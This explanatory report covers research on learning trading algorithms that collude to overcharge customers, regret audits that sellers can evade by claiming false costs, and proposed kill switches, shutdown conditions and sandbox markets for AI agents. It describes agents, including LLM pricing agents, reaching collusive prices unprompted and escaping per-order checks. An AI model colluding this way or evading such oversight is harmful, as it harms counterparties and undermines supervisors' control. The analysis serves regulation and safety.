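The simulated speculators used Q-learning, like the fund investors in Anand and colleagues' experiment, but their estimates also included future profits. Each algorithm chose its order based on the security's current value and on the price and value in the previous period. It had no information about who else was trading. When prices were easy to read, the algorithms learned to collude in roughly this way:

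1. Early in training, they all choose orders mostly at random. Large orders pay well against such opponents, so each algorithm learns to place them.
2. As random choices become rarer, they all place large orders at the same time. Profits fall, and so do their estimates of what large orders pay.
3. Occasional experiments show that small orders pay better after periods in which the price moved only moderately. Small orders themselves cause moderate price moves, so this situation keeps recurring.
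4. After a big price move, large orders still look best, so all the algorithms place them. This makes cheating unprofitable, because a cheater's large order causes a big price move and lower profits in the next period.

To test this explanation, Dou and colleagues disturbed the price with an outside order after training. An order about 0.25% as large as a speculator's average order caused no reaction. Orders of 2.5% or more made both algorithms trade more heavily in the next period, and slightly more heavily in the one after. When the researchers removed the previous price from the algorithms' inputs, Δ fell to zero. This is good evidence that the reaction to prices sustained the collusion.

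Economists described this strategy for human firms in the 1980s. It works only if traders can tell from the price whether someone has cheated, which requires little noise trading and many information-insensitive investors. In these simulations, nearly all of the speculators' profits came from those investors.

### A shared learning bias

When there was a lot of noise trading, the algorithms colluded because of the hot stove effect, the same bias that caused investors to leave a sound fund. If noise traders happen to buy just as an algorithm places a large buy order, the price jumps, the algorithm loses heavily, and it stops placing large orders. A lucky profit doesn't have a lasting effect, because the algorithm keeps placing large orders and later results correct its estimate.

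This bias affects large orders most because their profits vary most with the noise. All the speculators therefore end up trading cautiously, which raises their combined profits. Each could earn more by trading more heavily, but none of them learns this.

When Dou and colleagues forced one algorithm to trade more heavily for one period, it gained at the second algorithm's expense. The second didn't retaliate, and the first returned to its smaller orders in the next period. The same bias appeared when information-insensitive investors were scarce, even with little noise trading. The market maker then tries hard to infer the security's value from the orders, so informed traders hold back and noise dominates the price.

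As noise trading increased from a low level, Δ first fell because prices became harder to interpret, then rose as the learning bias became the stronger effect. No tested level of noise produced competitive profits on average.

The two causes also make a remedy hard to design. Dou and colleagues warn that limiting an algorithm's memory could prevent punishment but strengthen the learning bias. Publishing more trading data could also increase collusion, since giving the algorithms past order flows led to more collusion through punishment. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a research review, leaves unresolved whether more openness among algorithms would reduce or increase collusion.

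### Market makers that stop undercutting

Learning algorithms can also overcharge when they act as market makers. *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets* (Colliard, Foucault and Lovo, 2025) ran 1,000 simulations in which two Q-learning market makers quoted prices to a million clients in turn. Each client wanted one share and bought it from the cheaper market maker if the price was low enough.

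The competitive price in this market is above the share's average value, because clients are more likely to buy when the share is worth more. For example, suppose a share is equally likely to pay $9 or $11, and 60% of the sales happen when it pays $11. The average payoff of the shares sold is then

0.6 × 11 + 0.4 × 9 = $10.20,

so a market maker has to charge $10.20 to break even. The algorithms did learn to charge more when clients were better informed, but they settled well above the competitive price.

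Colliard and colleagues designed the experiment so that the algorithms could not punish each other. The algorithms overcharged because they failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. Suppose both market makers charge 20 cents more than the competitive price and, for simplicity, every client buys. Each serves half the clients and earns 10 cents per client, averaged over all clients. Undercutting by one cent would win all the clients and earn 19 cents per client, 9 cents more. If both charge only 6 cents too much, the gain from undercutting is just 2 cents. With equally noisy profits, it takes about 20 times as many trials to detect the smaller gain. Prices therefore fall early in training, then stop falling because the algorithms experiment too rarely to find the remaining gain.

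This explains why, other things equal, the algorithms surprisingly charged a larger markup over the competitive price when clients had no private information. Their profits were noisier in that case, so they had more trouble learning to undercut.

The trained algorithms also reacted unevenly to changes in volatility. When the share became more volatile, their profits fell and they quickly raised their prices, but when it became less volatile, their profits rose, which reinforced the price they were already charging. Prices could therefore stay high after each turbulent period unless someone retrains the algorithms.

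Reducing the minimum price step below a certain size made quotes less competitive. Smaller steps make undercutting cheaper, but with more prices to choose from, the algorithms try each one less often.

### How far the simulations apply to real markets

In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the financial writer Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion", asking how there can be a secret agreement without any agreement. He is right about the ordinary meaning of the word, but Dou and colleagues define collusion by its results: the traders earn more than they would under competition, and any of them could gain for a while, at the others' expense, by abandoning the strategy that produces those profits. The choice of word may affect whether anyone is guilty of something, but it doesn't change how much customers lose.

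A more serious problem is the length of training. Dou and colleagues' algorithms took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. If each period lasted one second of a US trading day, this would take between 3.4 and about 8,500 years. The figures are partly due to a strict stopping rule, which required every strategy to stay the same for a million periods in a row. Dou and colleagues point out that hedge funds often train such algorithms in simulated markets, which can run much faster than real ones. But a firm's simulator doesn't contain its rivals' real algorithms, and nobody has shown that algorithms that learn to collude with substitutes would still collude with the real ones.

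The results might also depend on settings that the researchers chose, such as how fast the algorithms learn and how long they keep experimenting. Dou and colleagues found collusion across a broad range of settings. Colliard and colleagues let the market makers choose their own settings. The market makers had no reason to experiment more than in the original tests, because when one learned to undercut, its rival eventually learned to do the same, and both earned less. In an earlier version of their paper, Dou and colleagues also found that speculators' algorithms often settled on less advanced settings when they could choose. A newcomer would have less reason to hold back, since it has no share of the existing profits to protect.

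The biggest weakness is probably that the agents are so simple. Like the simulated fund investors, they learn only from the actions they take, whereas a real market maker can often use its rival's quotes to calculate what a lower price would have earned. This weakens the case for the learning bias more than the case for punishment, which became stronger when the algorithms had more information.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), pricing agents built on language models reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds, without long training or instructions to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions greatly affected those prices. The agents sold goods in a simulated market with few sellers, so the experiment doesn't show that language models would behave the same way when acting as speculators or market makers.

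Competitors could also enter the market and bring prices back down. Both sets of simulations partly support this. Increasing the number of speculators from two to nine eventually reduced collusion, and adding market makers brought quotes closer to the competitive price. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) finds that, in a theoretical pricing game, even one seller who sets prices by hand can destabilise collusion among AI agents. But an entrant needs fast systems and good information, so entry may be slow in the markets where these algorithms work best.

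There is little evidence from real markets. Colliard and colleagues cite a study of Canadian stocks in which trading became cheaper as more high-frequency market makers entered. In standard theory, two market makers are enough for full competition, so the continued fall in trading costs fits their explanation better, though it could also have other causes, such as differences in speed between the firms. Outside finance, a study of German petrol stations linked pricing software to higher margins, but the researchers had to infer from price patterns which stations used it. No study has yet shown that learning algorithms collude in a real securities market.

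### Why order checks and message searches miss it

If such collusion did occur, a per-action check would not detect it. A quote six cents too high on a $10 share is 0.6% from the competitive price, well within a 5% price band. Colluding speculators place smaller orders than competing ones, so they are less likely to reach a size limit. An aggregate exposure limit doesn't help either, because it caps what a principal can lose, while collusion harms the principal's counterparties.

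Competition authorities usually look for messages between firms or other evidence of a shared plan. Dou and colleagues' algorithms exchanged no messages, and nobody programmed them to cooperate. If several firms bought the same algorithm from one supplier, investigators could at least examine the contracts. *Algorithmic collusion: A critical review* (2021) describes the legality of agreements that AI forms without instructions, and liability for them, as controversial.

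Supervisors could instead search trading data for punishments, meaning bursts of heavy trading after unusual price moves. This might catch the first kind of collusion but would miss the learning bias, which involves no punishment. Comparing actual prices with competitive ones would catch both, but nobody can observe the competitive price.

### Auditing an algorithm's regret

Hartline and co-authors propose a test that doesn't require knowing the competitive price. It uses regret, which is the extra profit a seller could have earned by charging different prices while everyone else behaved as they did. In the earlier example, where two market makers each charge 6 cents too much, each earns 3 cents per client and could have earned 5 by undercutting, so the regret is 2 cents per client.

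Both kinds of collusion leave this profit unclaimed, so both should produce high regret. A seller that competes hard should have little regret, because its strategy is already close to the best response to the market. The auditor doesn't need messages or evidence of intent.

The comparison used to measure regret has to be detailed enough to detect overcharging. Suppose the competitive price is $10.20 on half of all days and $10.34 on the other half, and two market makers always charge 6 cents more. They split the clients evenly, so each earns an average of 3 cents per client in the market. No fixed price would have earned either of them more. For example, a market maker that charged $10.39 every day would win all the clients on expensive days and none on cheap ones, for an average of 2.5 cents. Each algorithm therefore has no regret when measured against the best fixed price, even though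 it always charges more than the competitive price.

Calibrated regret solves this by allowing a different replacement for each price the algorithm used. Replacing $10.26 with $10.25, and $10.40 with $10.39, would have earned 5 cents per client, so the calibrated regret is 2 cents. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, also prefer calibrated regret because an opponent can manipulate an algorithm that meets only the weaker standard into charging high prices.

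The original proposal, *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), sets a threshold for acceptable regret. A seller whose regret is plausibly at least twice the threshold fails with high probability, at a level the regulator chooses. A seller below the threshold is likely to pass if its algorithm has collected enough data. Passing therefore certifies that the seller responded well to the market it faced, including its rivals' prices, but not that those prices were low.

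An auditor can estimate what a different price would have earned only if the algorithm sometimes tried that price. The original proposal therefore lets developers add price experiments to a good algorithm, although this slightly raises its regret and lengthens its running time. The refined test calculates the highest regret consistent with the data, so gaps in the data make a seller more likely to fail. Hartline and colleagues prove that this test passes at least as many sellers as any other test that reliably fails those with lasting regret.

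A rough calculation shows how much data this could take. Suppose a market maker's profit per client has a standard deviation of 5 cents, and the auditor wants to distinguish a regret of 0.1 cents from one of 0.2 cents, with a 5% chance of error in each direction. Under a standard normal approximation, the algorithm has to try the alternative price on about

(3.29 × 5 ÷ 0.1)² ≈ 27,000 clients.

If it tries that price 1% of the time, it needs 2.7 million clients. A market maker in popular shares could serve that many fairly quickly, but one in rarely traded options might never reach that number. Doubling the noise quadruples the number of clients needed, so the audit is slowest in noisy markets, where the learning bias is also strongest.

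Hartline and colleagues show that a seller can cheat the audit by pretending to have higher costs. If the market maker with a true cost of $10.20 behaves as if its cost were $10.24, its price of $10.26 seems reasonable, because it appears to earn 2 cents on half the clients and would appear to do no better by undercutting to earn 1 cent on all of them. Regulators could limit the costs that a seller may claim. This should be easier for market makers than for most sellers, because regulators can work out much of what each trade cost from later share prices, although the cost of bearing risk is harder to check.

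The audit would also need changes before it could cover speculators, who choose quantities instead of prices. The auditor would have to estimate how far a larger order would have moved the price, and an error in that estimate could hide regret or produce a false finding of it.

Even a genuine pass on a regret test doesn't limit how much customers lose. Suppose prices move in one-cent steps and two market makers each charge 2 cents above cost. Neither has any regret, because undercutting the other by a cent would double its sales but halve its profit per share. On 100 million shares a day, their customers would pay $2 million a day above cost.

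## Proposals to limit AI agents across a whole market

Limiting one firm or auditing one algorithm can't stop agents at many firms from selling together. During 2026, the Bank of England, the UK's central bank, considered measures that could. One was a kill switch for AI agents across an entire market, but at the end of November this still appeared to be a question rather than a proposal. Researchers at Google DeepMind had already proposed, in December 2025, separate markets in which agents must meet certain conditions before they can trade.

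### Decisions, studies and questions at the Bank of England

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee looks for threats to the whole UK financial system. In a judgement published in April, it found no such threat yet from firms' use of AI, but the Bank expected the risks to increase, "potentially rapidly", because firms intended to deploy more advanced systems. The Committee's only decision on agents was to ask the Bank and the FCA to do more work on their use in payments and financial markets.

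Some of that work is a set of simulations called Project Logos, which the Bank runs with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements. Language-model agents manage portfolios in a simulated market, and the researchers look for design features that cause the agents to herd. Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said in her 30 June speech *Agents of change* that the project could also explore remedies, but she reported no results.

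In the same speech, Breeden asked whether the risk of a meltdown caused by faulty AI calls for new guardrails, such as a kill switch or circuit breaker that could restrict or halt trading across the whole market. She also asked whether designers could build public policy goals into agents' objectives. In a Reuters report, Seers (2026) described the kill switches as "under consideration", which is slightly too strong, since Breeden only listed them among things the simulations could explore. But Seers correctly noted that the Bank's position had changed. The Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were sufficient, and Breeden now said they "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents".

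Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Committee, also became more worried. In October 2025, he told Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In a November 2026 speech, which doesn't commit the Committee to anything, he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

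Two weeks later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) gave the Committee's view that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported that the Committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, and called for safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority.

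A survey that the Bank and the FCA published in October supports the view that use is limited. Among the 105 firms that answered in full, 80% had agents that support human decisions, 46% had agents that can act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that these results describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector. Like ESMA's survey, this one doesn't measure how much trading the agents do.

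### Finding the agents' orders

To stop AI agents, an exchange has to know which orders are theirs. European rules require firms to mark orders that come from algorithms and to identify the algorithm, but the mark doesn't show whether the algorithm follows fixed rules, a learned policy or a language model. Robinhood can identify its customers' agents easily because they trade only in dedicated accounts, but an agent that logs in to a broker's website with its owner's password looks like a person.

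Banks handling payments can also see little about who agents are or what their owners have authorised them to do, according to The Business Times' *Your AI agent could soon manage your money. What could go wrong?*, and JPMorgan Chase and Citi have blocked or restricted other companies' agents. Singapore's central bank is planning a "Know Your Agent" protocol that would let agents make transactions securely. In the UK, the FCA plans a common framework for agents' identity and delegated authority. It already expects firms to work out how to recognise a customer's agent and check its permissions, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*.

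A stop would need labels with more detail than "AI". If the label also gave the model and its version, an exchange could stop only the agents affected by a faulty update. If it gave the agent's job, the exchange could treat a market maker differently from an agent selling a client's shares. The broker would have to attach the label, because an agent could misreport its own details.

Classification would still cause disputes. A firm may feed a learned price forecast into a fixed program, or have a person approve each of an agent's proposals with one click. If a regulator can stop only labelled orders, firms, especially those that most need to trade in a crisis, have a good reason to argue that their orders don't need the label.

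### Choosing a trigger

Existing market-wide halts react to prices, which don't show who caused a fall. Breeden's question was about faulty models, so a stop of that kind would need evidence of a fault. This is difficult because serious AI faults are probably behind only a small share of large price falls. Suppose they cause 20 out of every 1,000, and a detector catches 90% of those but also wrongly blames AI for 10% of the others. It would order

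20 × 0.9 + 980 × 0.1 = 18 + 98 = 116 stops,

and 98 of them, or 84%, would be mistakes. Even a detector with a false alarm rate of 2% would be wrong about half the time.

Looking for faults would also miss one of the Committee's concerns, reported by Business Quarter, that agents could disrupt markets even when each one does what its designers intended. A trigger based on behaviour would cover this case. For example, an exchange could stop agents if the price has fallen 5% and they account for more than half of net selling. The exchange wouldn't have to diagnose a fault, but it would sometimes stop agents that were right to sell after bad news.

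Regulators have few real cases to base such thresholds on. The FCA plans to extend its reporting rules for major incidents to cover significant AI failures and near misses, which should help, especially if firms include the orders that led to each one. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published indicators in October 2025 for monitoring AI adoption and related weaknesses, such as dependence on a few suppliers. Indicators like these can show where many agents might fail together, but they change too slowly to trigger a stop within minutes.

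### Who could order a stop

An exchange can reject labelled orders, but only on its own venue, and agents can quickly send those orders elsewhere. Brokers can cut off their own customers' agents. To stop agents across a whole market this way, hundreds of brokers would have to act at almost the same time, including some whose customers' agents were making money and causing no trouble.

A model supplier could stop far more agents at once by cutting off access to its model. But orders already waiting at an exchange would stay there, and the agents that placed them could no longer cancel them. The cutoff would also affect everyone else who uses the model, including hospitals and schools.

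In the UK, regulators have powers over suppliers that the Treasury designates as critical to finance. In April, the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee complained that these powers were "sitting unused", according to The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026), and a minister said they expected the first designations during the year. The regime is mainly meant to keep important services running, so it is not an obvious basis for switching one off.

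Hall said in 2025 that if the Bank spotted a problem, it would usually talk to the firms involved first and then to regulators. This is sensible for a risk that grows over months, but it would be much too slow for a fall like the one in 2010. A stop would need thresholds agreed in advance and someone with the authority to act on them. It would also need agreements with other countries, because UK regulators can't order an exchange in Chicago to reject an agent's orders.

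### Open positions and unfinished hedges

Suppose an agent has bought $10 million of shares and is selling share-index futures to protect against a fall in the market. It is stopped after selling $6 million of futures. If the market then falls by 5%, the shares lose $500,000 and the futures gain $300,000, so the firm loses $200,000 that a completed hedge would have saved.

The stop could allow orders that reduce an agent's risk, which would let the agent sell the other $4 million of futures. But if a hundred firms are in this situation, the permitted orders add up to $400 million of sales in a falling market. The futures exchange also can't tell that these orders reduce risk unless it knows about the shares, because in its own records each sale appears to make the agent's position larger.

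During a stop, humans could take over from the agents if the firm has enough traders. If five people supervise 500 agents, each would suddenly have a hundred positions to manage. Breeden thinks keeping a human in the loop for every agent action is unlikely to be realistic, and a stop would create the same staffing problem all at once. Agents that trade with borrowed money also need to keep sending collateral to their lenders, so a stop should block orders but not these payments.

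### A stop that removes the buyers

A stop can make a price fall worse because some of the agents it removes are market makers. Suppose a share trades at $100, and the order book has offers to buy 2,000 shares at every ten-cent step below that, 1,400 from AI market makers and 600 from other traders. After some bad news, AI agents want to sell 20,000 shares and other investors want to sell 30,000.

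1. If nobody intervenes, the 50,000 shares use up 25 steps of the order book, and the price falls to $97.50.
2. If a regulator stops all AI agents before the selling starts, only 30,000 shares are for sale, but each step now has only 600 buyers' worth of demand.
3. The remaining sales therefore use up 50 steps, and the price falls to $95.
4. The larger fall triggers other investors' stop-loss orders, and some of the remaining market makers withdraw.

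Removing 40% of the selling has doubled the fall, even before the fourth step. If a is the agents' share of the selling and b is their share of the offers to buy, then

fall with the stop ÷ fall without it = (1 − a) ÷ (1 − b).

In the example, this is 0.6 ÷ 0.3, or 2. The stop helps only if agents do a larger share of the selling than of the buying. If they did 80% of the selling, the stop would reduce the fall by a third. A regulator would have to know both shares at the moment of the stop, and they can change within seconds.

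Blocking only the agents' sales would limit the price fall to $98.50 as long as market makers kept buying, because the other investors' 30,000 shares would meet the full 2,000 offers per step. But a market maker that can't resell what it buys will soon stop buying. The regulator could exempt agents registered as market makers, but the operators of other agents would then want to register them too. The regulator could reasonably require exempt agents to commit to quoting prices throughout the stop.

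A short halt to all trading avoids the problem, because nobody can sell while the buyers are missing, and it doesn't depend on labels. The case for an AI-only stop is therefore strongest after a general halt has begun, when regulators and firms can find out which agents to keep out.

### Restarting

An exchange could use the halt to collect orders for an opening auction, reject those from a faulty model version, and check whether enough buyers remain. If too few remain, it could extend the halt or let more agents back in. These steps would take longer than the usual pause. Removing a bad software update may be quick, but testing a replacement model properly could take days.

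Many agents will also have the same reason to trade when the exchange readmits them. A fall in prices may have pushed them over their loss limits, so they could all sell in the first second. If agents have $400 million to sell, the exchange could readmit them in eight groups over four hours, so that about $50 million reaches the market every half hour. The first group would get better prices if the market continued to fall, so assigning agents to groups at random would be fairer than letting the fastest firms go first.

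Someone also has to decide when an excluded model is safe. Its supplier understands it best but loses money while it is excluded. The brokers know how their customers' agents behaved but can't see inside the model. A regulator could require evidence from both, but would probably need its own technical staff to judge the evidence.

### Markets built for agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), the Google DeepMind proposal, covers more than financial trading. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually refers to one system that can do most kinds of intellectual work, but Tomašev and colleagues argue that such abilities may first appear in a network of more limited agents that buy services from one another. Testing each agent separately could then miss what they can do together.

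One proposal is to create "sandbox economies", markets for AI agents with no links to the outside economy or only controlled ones. These markets would have four layers of protection, which are meant to compensate if any one of them fails.

| Layer | Main rules | Intended effect on collective harm |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Controlled links to the outside, verified identities, transaction records, reputations, circuit breakers | Contain losses and interrupt dangerous activity |
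| Safety of each agent | Resistance to manipulation, reliable shutdown, confinement, alignment with its instructions and the market's rules | Keep unsafe agents out and make the others possible to stop |
| Monitoring | Real-time tracking of risks, independent human overseers, deliberate attempts to break the system | Detect group behaviour that no single agent reveals |
| Regulation | Legal liability, standards, insurance, limits on concentrated power | Give owners a reason to prevent harm and settle who pays |

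The second layer contains the entry conditions, which should exclude, for example, any agent that fails to shut down reliably. These conditions would solve several of the problems with a stop in an ordinary market, because every participant would already have an identity, a responsible owner and a working off switch. They wouldn't solve the problem of missing buyers, because a circuit breaker inside the sandbox could also remove the agents that supply liquidity.

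The controlled links could work as an aggregate limit. If agents could send no more than $1 million a day out of the sandbox, they could spend no more than that in outside markets, however many of them acted together. Tomašev and colleagues leave the choice of figure to whoever builds the market. Such a cap would not protect people whose money is inside the sandbox. Isolation could even hurt them, because the cap would also limit outside arbitrageurs, whose buying can support a falling price.

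The benefit of four layers depends on whether they fail independently. If each independently misses 10% of dangerous events, all four together miss one in 10,000. But several of them rely on the identity records. If those records are wrong in 5% of cases and every layer fails in those cases, the four together miss slightly more than 5% of dangerous events, about 500 times as many.

The proposal is a design and reports no experiments. There is evidence for parts of it, mostly from different settings. Stock exchanges have used trading halts in real crises, brokers have firm-level kill switches, and Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated a shared loss budget for purchasing agents. Apparently no one has tested the four layers together, or whether an agent's safety certificate predicts how it behaves among thousands of others.

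It is also unclear why anyone would move existing trading into a sandbox. People, fixed programs and agents already trade with one another in share and bond markets, and an agent that fails the sandbox's entry conditions could continue to trade there. The design is easier to apply to new markets, such as those in which agents pay one another for data or computing power, because its rules could be in place before much money is involved.

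### Reasons to hold back

Agents may make markets safer. The Bank of England's 2025 assessment of AI, *Financial Stability in Focus*, noted that AI lets firms use new sources of data. If agents read different data, their trades should become less alike, and more of their gains and losses would cancel out. Agents that can estimate a share's value quickly may also buy during a panic, while human investors are still finding out what happened. A market-wide stop would remove these agents along with the harmful ones.

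There is also a reasonable argument that regulators already have enough powers. The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told Parliament in October that the regulator wasn't seeking new powers over AI and would concentrate on using those it had. Firms remain responsible for their agents, and existing trading halts apply to all orders, including those placed by agents. This argument is convincing for faults inside one firm but weaker for harm that many firms' agents cause together.

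The danger may be further off than official warnings suggest. Experts interviewed for *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) thought technical obstacles and customers' inertia would keep agents from emptying bank accounts any time soon. This is only weak reassurance about trading, since people who connect an agent to a brokerage account want it to trade.

A common switch could also create new risks. Suppose 50 firms each have their own kill switch, and each switch has a 1% chance of going off by mistake in a year. The chance that at least one does is about 39%, but the other firms can usually keep trading. If all 50 depend on one switch with the same 1% chance, the average number of firms stopped by mistake is still 0.5 a year, but a mistake stops all 50 at once, including every market maker among them. An attacker who wanted to crash the market would also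 need to break into only one system. Requiring two separate authorities to approve each stop would reduce both dangers, but it would also delay necessary stops.
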